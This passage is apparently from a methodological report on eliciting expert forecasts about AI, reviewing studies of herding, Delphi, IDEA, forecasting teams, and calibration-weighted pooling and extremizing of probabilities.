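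A group's average doesn't move if everyone shifts towards it by the same fraction, so something else must explain why the decentralised networks improved. Becker found that people whose first answers were further from the truth made larger revisions. The correlation was 0.41, and still 0.25 after allowing for inaccurate people's tendency to start further from their neighbours. Networks where this pattern was stronger improved more.

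The five engineers who trusted a faulty survey gave dates of 2015, 2020, 2026, 2029 and 2033 for the tunnel. Their average was 2024.6, and the true date was 2030. If the two engineers furthest from the true date, who guessed 2015 and 2020, move halfway to the average while the others keep their guesses, the average rises to 2026.0. If the two with the latest guesses move halfway instead, it falls to 2023.3. An exchange of views can therefore reduce even an error that everyone shares, provided that the people who are most wrong are also the most willing to change their guesses.

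Whether exchanging answers makes a group more accurate probably depends on whether people can tell their own good guesses from their bad ones. Someone who has no idea how many sweets fit in a jar usually knows they are guessing. But some questions attract confident wrong answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments in which a group's accuracy after an exchange depended strongly on how often people were confidently wrong. Most of the learning came from participants who had been willing to say they were undecided.

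Lack of feedback is a serious obstacle to applying Becker's result to AI. A policy specialist may sensibly defer to an engineer about chip production, but nobody has been able to learn from experience how confident to be about when AI will outperform people at most work. Those who hold firm on that question may simply be stubborn or well known.

The effect of social influence also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in all, including those of Lorenz and Becker. They model the group's final answer as a weighted average of one randomly chosen person's estimate and the group's ordinary average. Groups with more equal influence did better when the first estimates were spread evenly around their centre,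 while groups with more concentrated influence did better when a few estimates were enormously high.

Giving one person extra weight can bring a group's estimate closer to the truth most of the time. Suppose the true answer is 100, nine people say 100 and a tenth says 10,000. The plain average is 1,090. If one person, chosen at random, receives a third of the total weight and the average receives the rest, the estimate falls to 760 nine times out of ten. When the extra weight goes to the person who said 10,000, the estimate rises to about 4,060. Almaatouq and colleagues judge the arrangements by how often each comes closer to the truth, and they note that another standard could change the ranking.

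Forecasts of AI's arrival can have a long tail of this kind, since some experts give dates a century or more away. But reporting the median already limits the effect of extreme forecasts without giving anyone extra influence. Concentrating influence would therefore do little to help such a panel, and it would expose everyone to one person's mistakes.

### Answering in turn

In these experiments everyone gave a private first answer before seeing anything. Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt removed that step in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), they seated groups of 10 to 14 people at computers and gave them 30 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes was larger. People answered one after another, and in one of two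 conditions they could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option.

On the 25 questions that most people got right alone, seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate but majorities more likely to be wrong. Across eight sessions, with 200 majority decisions in each condition, wrong majorities rose from 21 without influence to 40 with it, according to Frey and van de Rijt's appendix. In a second experiment, held online with groups of up to 100, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but early wrong majorities on hard questions persisted to the end.

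The result can reverse when most people are initially wrong. On such questions, the majority in groups of 100 was right 9% of the time when members answered alone and 30% of the time when they could see earlier answers. If most people share a misconception, a large group answering independently is almost certain to vote for it, but when members see earlier answers, the first few are sometimes right by chance and later members follow them. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the main result because the experiments included few questions of this kind and the pattern did not appear in the online groups of 15.

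Public debate about AI resembles the sequential condition more than the private one. Well-known researchers state their views over several years, and others hear them before they are surveyed. The experiments exaggerate the danger of herding in one way, because participants could see only the tally of earlier choices. AI researchers can also read one another's reasons, so a later speaker may notice that a popular view rests on a weak argument.

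### Earnings forecasts with the crowd's answer hidden

People in laboratory groups have little at stake in their answers. Users of Estimize, the earnings forecasting site that Da and Huang studied, include professional analysts as well as students, and they build a public record on questions that resolve within months. Before forecasting, a user can open a page showing the current consensus and everyone's individual forecasts, and the site records who opens it.

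Da and Huang examined 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements made between 2012 and 2015. For each announcement, they compared forecasters who had opened the page showing other people's forecasts with those who had not. Viewers had smaller individual errors on average in 54% of cases, but the non-viewers' consensus was more accurate in 59% of cases because their forecasts were more varied. Da and Huang estimate that the consensus is 3.8 cents per share less accurate when everyone has looked than when nobody has, which is more than the median error of three cents.

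People may look at the page mainly when they know little, which would distort this kind of comparison. To avoid this, Da and Huang arranged with the company in 2015 to hide the page's information from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. They matched each blind forecast with an ordinary one made at about the same time. The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their consensus was significantly more accurate.

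The users then saw the page and could change their answers. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The sample was small, but the company found the results convincing enough to make all forecasting blind from November 2015, and the consensus became more accurate over the following year.

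Da and Huang describe the users as herding, though by the stricter definition they weren't. The study compares the weight each forecaster put on private information with the weight that would have minimised that person's expected error. Users who hadn't opened the page gave their private information about 74% too much weight, and users who had opened it gave it about 18% too much, by a calculation from Da and Huang's regression. Even the users who had opened the page deferred to the crowd less than they should have to minimise their own errors, but their deference still made the consensus less accurate.

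The pilot seems to contradict Becker, since users gave a private answer first, then revised it, and the group became less accurate. The most likely reason is whose forecasts they saw. Some Estimize users attracted far more views than others, and Da and Huang found that these users were no more accurate than the rest. Later forecasts still moved towards theirs, and their mistakes stayed in the consensus. Estimize therefore looks more like Becker's centralised networks than his decentralised ones. Anonymous revision, as in Delphi, at least hides who made each forecast.

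This is the best evidence for collecting answers blind on panels about AI risk, because it comes from a randomised trial with forecasters who had a stake in the result. But blind collection helped because users knew useful things that the page did not show, so it may help less with AI experts who rely on the same public sources. Users also followed the wrong people, even though quarterly earnings gave them a chance to learn whose forecasts deserved attention. People forecasting AI have far less to go on when deciding whom to follow.

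### Analysts whose jobs depend on their forecasts

Stock analysts at brokerages forecast under their own names and can lose their jobs. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their positions after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as reputational theories predict. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that boldness increased with an analyst's experience, past accuracy and brokerage size, and that bold forecasts were more accurate.

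Career incentives can also bias a whole profession's judgments in the same direction, even if its members don't copy each other. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts had better careers, but that among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones did better. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had helped to sell. Employees of AI companies may face a similar pressure, though it is unclear whether it favours confident predictions of progress, warnings of danger or both.

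Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati reached a nearly opposite conclusion about copying in *Who Herds?* (2006). Their test compares each forecast with actual earnings. Suppose the consensus for a company is $1.00 per share and an analyst forecasts $1.10. If that is the analyst's honest middle estimate, earnings should fall below $1.10 about half the time. If the analyst privately expects $1.15 but shades the forecast towards the consensus, earnings will exceed $1.10 more than half the time. If the analyst expects $1.05 but exaggerates the difference from the consensus, earnings will fall below $1.10 more than half the time.

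The three economists found that analysts systematically overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, a pattern the economists call anti-herding. Their test has the advantage that shared information, or a general optimism, among analysts does not look like herding.

The two findings can both be true because they rest on different measures. Hong and colleagues measure how far forecasts lie from the consensus, and a junior analyst who knows little has good reason to stay close to it. Bernhardt and his colleagues measure whether forecasts lie closer to the consensus than the analyst's information justifies. Juniors may stay closer to the consensus than seniors do, while analysts as a whole still stray further from it than their information justifies. That would also fit the finding that Estimize users gave too much weight to their private information.

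So similar forecasts are not enough to show that AI experts herd. The experts may even be exaggerating their differences. Using Bernhardt's test to find out would require a long series of forecasts and outcomes, which exists for quarterly earnings but not for the arrival of AGI.

### Shared errors in the constants of physics

Physicists who measure constants of nature have better instruments and far more feedback than anyone forecasting AI, yet they can still err in the same direction. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared older measurements and recommended values with later, more precise ones, and found that the published margins of uncertainty had consistently been too narrow.

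In a well-known case, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light in 1941 and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his recommendation was too low by about four times its stated uncertainty. Birge had several measurements, and they agreed well with each other.

Shared inputs are one cause of errors like this. Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was about 0.6% too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists used the electron's charge to calculate other constants, including Avogadro's number, so his error spread to them. Several constants listed in tables as separate results therefore depended on the same value.

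Another possible reason is the way people check their work. Experimenters search the apparatus for faults when a result is far from the accepted value. They have less reason to search when the result agrees with it, so they may publish with a fault still in place. This can pull results together even if nobody copies a number. Someone who builds a model of AI progress could do the same thing, revising the assumptions when the model gives 2150 and leaving them alone when it gives 2040.

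The historical record shows that experts can be too sure of a shared answer even when they measure something that already exists. A shared fault and selective checking both produce close agreement on a wrong value, so the record cannot cleanly separate the two. It also provides no figure that carries over to AI.

Physicists corrected the error in the measured speed of light by changing their method. In the late 1940s Louis Essen used microwaves in a metal cavity and obtained a value very close to the modern one.

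## Blind elicitation and Delphi compared

An organiser can't undo the influence of what experts have already read, but can control what they see of one another's answers. In blind elicitation, experts see none of the others' answers. In Delphi, they see a summary and can revise their own, and a newer procedure called IDEA adds a discussion. All three begin with a private answer from each expert.

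### The three procedures

In blind elicitation, the organiser sends everyone the same questions, each expert answers alone, and the organiser reports the median or mean. Experts can't see each other's answers, so they can't copy them, anchor on them or defer to whoever gave them. Published positions and shared reading still influence the answers, and an expert who misreads a question never finds out.

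Delphi grew out of work at RAND in the 1950s. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, defines it by anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary that serves as the group's answer. A typical exercise runs as follows:

1. Each expert privately answers a questionnaire.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.
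3. Each expert answers again. In many versions, experts whose answers fall outside the middle half explain why, and the organiser circulates their reasons without names.
4. After one or more further rounds, the organiser reports the median of the final answers.

Delphi's anonymity stops experts from following a senior colleague or guarding their reputation in front of the group. Nobody has to endorse the group's answer, because the organiser calculates it. But everyone can see the median, and an expert may move towards it just to avoid disagreeing with the group. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, warn that Delphi may lead to conformity for this reason.

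IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, describe these steps:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them.
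3. Each expert privately gives a final estimate.
4. The organiser aggregates the final estimates, usually by giving them equal weight.

The discussion is meant to settle what the question means and to test the evidence. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the procedure, participants do not seek consensus, and their scores stay anonymous in both rounds. This removes the pressure to agree aloud, but people can still drift towards the group's average or towards the most persuasive participant, whose identity they know if the discussion is held in person.

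### How feedback treats a well-informed outlier

In another version of the example with the tunnel that opens in 2030, engineers A to D rely on the faulty survey. Engineer E has also read the drilling log, which records a band of broken rock that the survey missed. The table gives a new set of first answers and two possible second rounds.

| Engineer | First answer | After seeing only the median | After reading E's reason |
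|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
| B | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
| C | 2022 | 2022 | 2027 |
| D | 2024 | 2023 | 2028 |
| E | 2032 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Median | 2022 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Mean | 2023.2 | 2022.6 | 2027.6 |

In the third column, the organiser reports only the median, 2022, and everyone moves halfway towards it. E started furthest from the median, so E moves the most, from two years late to three years early. The median stays eight years early and the mean gets slightly worse. The panel's estimates now reflect much less of what E knew, and nobody else has learned about the broken rock.

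In the last column, E explains what the log records, and the others can look it up. The others move halfway towards E's date, E keeps the same date, and the median ends up three years early instead of eight.

The range of answers halves in both cases, from 14 years to seven. The two sets of second answers have the same spread because every date in the last column is five years later than the date beside it. An organiser who looked only at how far the panel had converged could not tell the two cases apart.

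Sharing reasons helps when other people can check them, but it can also mislead the group. If E had picked up the wrong tunnel's log and this tunnel had opened in 2022, the same exchange would have moved the median from exactly right to five years late.

In experiments at RAND in 1968, Dalkey asked students questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, showed them the group's median and quartiles, and had them answer again. How much students changed their answers depended on how far their first answers were from the median and, much more weakly, on how far they were from the truth. Dalkey called these effects the "pull of the median" and the pull of the true answer.

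The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80. It tended to improve because people who kept their first answers were usually more accurate than people who changed them, much as Becker later found in his networks. E is the exception, a well-informed person whose answer looks like a mistake. Dalkey's results suggest that such a person is under heavy pressure to change it, since people were steadily more likely to change an answer the further it was from the median, at least until it was very far out.

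Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, since everyone could adopt the median without changing the group's answer. In Dalkey's data, groups whose first answers were closer together did have smaller errors on average, but after feedback the same spread went with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. He proposed telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider without a number to move towards.

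### Trials of Delphi

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the experiments comparing Delphi with other group methods.

| Delphi compared with | Studies favouring Delphi | Studies favouring the alternative | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Their tally of studies counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. They add that laboratory versions often differ from the original Delphi concept in the panel's expertise and the feedback it receives, so a better-designed Delphi might do better than the tally suggests.

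A later experiment shows roughly how large the effect is. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each procedure. Most groups had four to six people. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000.

| Procedure | What the students did | Average error, in percentage points |
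|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answered twice, seeing anonymous answers and comments in between | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Answered alone, talked face to face, then answered alone again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Traded contracts whose final value depended on the right answer | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Talked until they had a joint answer | 7.21 |

The differences between these four procedures were not statistically significant. Graefe and Armstrong also compared Delphi, nominal groups and markets with the mean of the members' private answers from before they interacted. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate overall than that mean. This comparison bears most directly on blind elicitation, but it slightly favors Delphi. The Delphi figure was a median, so some of the gain may have come from the median's resistance to extreme guesses.

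The questions also gave everyone the same starting point. For example, the one about older Americans included their share in 1900, which was 4.1%. None of the four procedures removes an anchor that is part of the question.

The market's result may have been weak because traders could see the price move but not why, so a student who knew something useful could push the price without persuading anyone. Graefe and Armstrong suggest that adding a forum or chat room might help. They also expect structured procedures to have a bigger advantage when people know different things, and ordinary meetings to do worse when some members outrank others, though neither condition applied to their students.

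The earlier RAND work weakly supports the same conclusion. In one of Dalkey's experiments, two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, with each group using discussion for half and anonymous questionnaires for the other half. The questionnaire answer was better on 13 questions and the discussion answer on seven, which could easily be chance. Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13, and forecasts by people free to use any method were more accurate on two.

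These experiments offer surprisingly little evidence that circulating reasons helps. Dalkey gave one group reasons along with the medians and quartiles, gave a control group the figures alone, and found that the reasons did not improve accuracy. This does not refute the example of engineer E, because students guessing at almanac figures probably had few facts like the drilling log to share. Still, adding a comments box to a Delphi questionnaire does not guarantee that useful evidence will spread.

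### A test of IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA on forecasts by people who knew the subject. Participants forecast 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature, coral bleaching and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. Seventy-six people answered the first round. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups, sent each group its members' answers without names, and passed comments between members by email for ten days. Fifty-eight completed the second round, and monitoring data later settled 13 of the questions.

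| Result for the eight groups | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Median error score (lower is better) | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| True values falling inside the group's 80% range | 69% | 77% |

Both changes are small. The improvement from 69% to 77% is one more question out of 13. When a group's best estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The average error still fell, probably because some corrections were large.

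The comments show how large corrections can arise. One participant had put the starfish density at 60 per survey tow, apparently after confusing it with a percentage, and changed this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Another participant had been picturing the reef in the wrong place. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, and the facilitator clarified them between rounds.

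Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of herding. Participants changed a median of only three best estimates out of 13, so they seem to have been more attached to their own first answers than to the group's. But the study had no control group that answered twice without feedback, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking about the questions again.

Pooling all 58 people gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine, as one would expect if their errors were correlated. This suggests that an organiser with limited time may gain more by checking that experts understand the questions than by recruiting dozens more experts.

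### Forecasting teams

The largest comparison of solitary and collaborative forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which thousands of volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

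In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that shared news and reasons on a website. Some people in each arrangement also received training in probability or in imagining scenarios. The table shows average Brier scores for those who received neither, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. This version of the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give a score of 0.5.

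| When people made the forecast | Alone | Alone, seeing others' forecasts | In a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Seeing other people's estimates improved accuracy slightly, and working in a team improved it considerably more. The team advantage appeared mainly after the first week, which fits the idea that members benefited from sharing news as it arrived. Teams whose members wrote more comments tended to be more accurate. In the second year, team members were better calibrated than people working alone, so discussion had not merely made them more confident.

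Mellers and colleagues consider this strong evidence against those who favour independence. It is strong evidence that teamwork makes individuals more accurate. But on Estimize, seeing others' forecasts helped individuals while making the consensus worse. The team results don't show whether the same thing happened here, because the comparison used individual scores rather than the pooled forecasts of the teams and of an equal number of people working alone. Team members also received extra instruction in how to challenge and explain forecasts, so the trial tested teamwork and that instruction together.

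Even the individual scores are disputed. Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, and team members answered fewer questions than people working alone. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models that separate forecasting ability from the choice of questions and timing. In their best-fitting models, the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed.

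The original analysis partly accounted for this. It compared scores within each question, and the advantage of teams remained after controlling for the date of a person's first forecast and how often they updated it. Mellers also argues, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, that choosing questions and timing well is part of forecasting skill. That may be true of a tournament, but it matters less to a panel whose members all answer the same questions in the same month. She has proposed a joint trial with Hauenstein's group in which everyone would do the same.

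In a separate analysis of data on 982 participants in the tournament, *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) also found that teams beat individuals. It studied what team members wrote to one another and found that teams did better if they were more cooperative or reasoned explicitly in probabilities. So the benefit probably depends on both whether people talk and how they do it.

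### When to let experts talk

Discussion helps most when one person knows something that others can check, or when someone has misunderstood the question. If only E has read a drilling log, averaging gives E's answer just one-fifth of the weight, and the median may not reflect it at all. A mistake like the 60 starfish also stays in a blind average until someone notices it. AI panels seem likely to have both problems, since they bring together engineers, economists and policy specialists and ask them about loosely defined events such as a "catastrophe".

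The argument for keeping experts blind to each other's answers is that once they have adjusted to a visible median or a prominent colleague, no later calculation can fully recover what each of them would have said alone.

The trials conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different conditions. Blind answers did better on Estimize, where users mostly saw numbers and some people attracted far more attention than others. Feedback did better in most of the Delphi experiments, which hid who had given each answer. Teams did best in the Good Judgment Project, where people exchanged evidence and received scores on questions that closed after about three months on average. Nobody has run a comparable trial on forecasts that take decades to resolve. Without timely scores, teams may well have a smaller advantage.

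Delphi and IDEA both start with a blind round, so an organiser can publish its results alongside the final ones with almost no extra work. If the median forecast moves from 2045 to 2038 and experts cite a new result in their comments that several of them had missed, the later figure is probably better. If it moves that far without anyone offering a new fact or correcting a misreading, readers have good reason to prefer the blind answers. The same check would be useful for the Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues.

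## Calibration-weighted pooling and other ways to combine judgments

Someone has to combine the experts' answers into a single figure, whether the organiser collects blind answers or revised ones. A simple mean or median treats every expert alike. Calibration-weighted pooling gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies have since used it in dozens of studies.

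### How the classical model works

Each expert answers the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For every question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An engineer whose 5% quantile for the cost of a tunnel is $200 million sees a 5% chance that it cost less. The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

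The calibration score compares those percentages with where the answers fell. Let N be the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ the shares of answers in the four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ the ideal shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The organiser calculates:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

T is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of T, the probability that an expert with perfect quantiles would get a T at least this large by chance. Organisers calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

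Suppose three engineers each answer ten seed questions about finished tunnels. Engineer A's intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the answers. T is 20 × [0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.89, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that this is the highest possible score with ten questions. Engineer C's intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside a range that should miss only one in ten. T is 15.0, and the score is about 0.002.

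Calibration alone would favour experts who give very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the organiser takes a range that covers everyone's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's information score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over their four intervals, averaged across questions, where p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the fraction of the extended range it takes up. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 are much further apart than 40, 50 and 60 but score about the same, because they put nearly half the probability between 15 and 17.

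An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Here the cut-off is 0.05 and the information scores are invented.

| Engineer | Answers in each interval | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 68% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 32% |
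| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.005 | 0% |

Engineer C's narrow ranges triple the information score, but C's calibration score is hundreds of times lower than A's, so C would get less than 1% of the weight even without a cut-off.

Calibration scores can penalize exactly correct estimates, as an example by Hanea and Nane shows. Engineer B gave the same answers as A except for four medians, which were exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, these four medians cut B's calibration score by more than half. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05, but the weights depend on those differences.

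The theory behind the model requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its level. The organiser tries each possible level, scores the resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the level with the highest product. This can give one expert all the weight. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes an 11-expert study of carp in Lake Erie in which all the weight went to an expert with a calibration score of 0.76. Two other experts had slightly higher products, but their calibration scores fell below the cut-off.

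### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighted and equal-weight pools in 33 professional studies. The weighted pool scored higher on the product of calibration and information in all but one study, typically 3.4 times as high. But this was an in-sample test, meaning that the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge them, so the weighted pools should be expected to score well.

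The decision analyst Robert Clemen had pressed this point nine years earlier in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He asked how the model performs on questions that played no part in setting the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to report each belief honestly. To test performance, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

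Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the seed questions in 13 studies into halves and used each half to set weights for the other. Weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time biases the test. For example, suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their pool gives each side 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour, by four to one, the expert who expects heads. The new pool gives tails only 32%, and the test then scores it on the removed tail. The flaw is real, but the example doesn't establish how much of Clemen's result it explains.

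Clemen worried that experts could improve their calibration scores by answering dishonestly. An expert whose ranges caught all ten answers, five above the expert's medians and five below, would score 0.55. If one of the answers had fallen above its range and another below, the score would have been 0.83, so an expert might give two absurd ranges on purpose. Cooke argues that honest answers give the best expected score in the long run. Ten questions are too few to count as a long run, though few experts are likely to go to such trouble.

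Colson and Cooke tested whether weighting experts improves on equal weighting by setting weights on 80% of the seed questions, testing them on the rest, and repeating this for every possible split. Weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, but its typical advantage shrank from 3.4 times to 1.4 times. On the new questions, the weighted pools had worse calibration scores than the equal-weight pools, but they did better overall because they were about twice as informative. Weighting therefore mostly gives users narrower but somewhat less reliable ranges. These tests measure the gain in information much better than the loss in calibration, since a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for testing.

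Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Weighting performed better in 42 of them. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so experts are normally poorly calibrated in their own fields.

They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the experts a thousand times, creating panels of imaginary people with no consistent skill. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others within a single questionnaire. The shuffling can't test whether the same people would also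 be better on a question about 2060.

Hemming and colleagues applied the model to their forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef. Weighting made little or no difference to the typical group's calibration score, but the best-performing weights raised its information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. This test was also in-sample, so it probably overstates the benefit of weighting. The researchers call the improvement modest, warn that it isn't guaranteed, and think weighting is most worth the effort when a decision is valuable enough or likely to end in court. Good questions were hard to find even for one of the world's most closely monitored reefs, because few measurements would arrive within three to six months.

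Economists have also found that, in other weighting schemes, weights that are optimal in theory often do no better than a simple average when they are estimated from past forecasts. Cooke's classical model has a better record, but he helped produce most of the favourable evidence and judged the pools by the model's own scores.

### Five probabilities and five answers

Organisers who question experts about AI catastrophe usually ask each one for a single probability. Suppose five experts answer 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 0.01%. The organiser could report the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. To use the geometric mean, the organiser multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

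Extremizing an average means pushing it away from 50%. A common method is to raise its odds to a power greater than 1, here 1.5. The last column of the table shows the results if the most sceptical expert had said one in a million (0.0001%) instead of one in ten thousand.

| Method | Smallest answer 0.01% | Smallest answer 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0.78% |
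| Mean, extremized | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.28% | 0.07% |

With the original five answers, the highest result is more than 25 times the lowest. A headline figure for AI risk can therefore depend more on how the organiser combines the answers than on the experts' disagreements.

The mean depends heavily on the largest answers. If the most worried expert said 60% instead of 20%, the mean would double to 15.4%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise only from 1.9% to 2.7%. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero whatever the others said. The median stays at 5% in all these cases.

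Whether the mean or the geometric mean is better depends on why the sceptic's answer is so small. The mean ignores most of what the sceptic knows if they have found a good reason why the catastrophe can't happen, but the geometric mean gives a casual choice enormous influence if they typed some zeros to express "very unlikely". No one can realistically check whether an expert can tell one in ten thousand from one in a million, so the median is a sensible default, ideally published with the individual answers.

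Taking the geometric mean of experts' probabilities, without first converting them to odds, can give results that don't add up to 100%. Colson and Cooke give the example of one expert who says 1% and another who says 99%. The geometric mean is about 10% for the event happening and also about 10% for it not happening. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 50% for each.

When experts forecast a date, each gives a whole distribution, so we must also choose whether to average their quantiles or their probabilities. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2035, and another is 90% sure of 2070 to 2075. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 2050 to 2055, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges as possibilities. Some statisticians recommend averaging quantiles, but in 18 of Colson and Cooke's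 33 studies, this method produced a combined forecast with a calibration score below 0.05.

The choice of pooling method matters even for a single best guess. Cooke and colleagues describe a question put to 48 experts about how many samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, averaging medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as pooling distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions, which an organiser can do with equal weights and no seed questions.

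### When to extremize

In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. Otherwise the average is underconfident, because each forecaster allows for not knowing what the others know, and averaging keeps that caution even when the group's combined evidence is strong.

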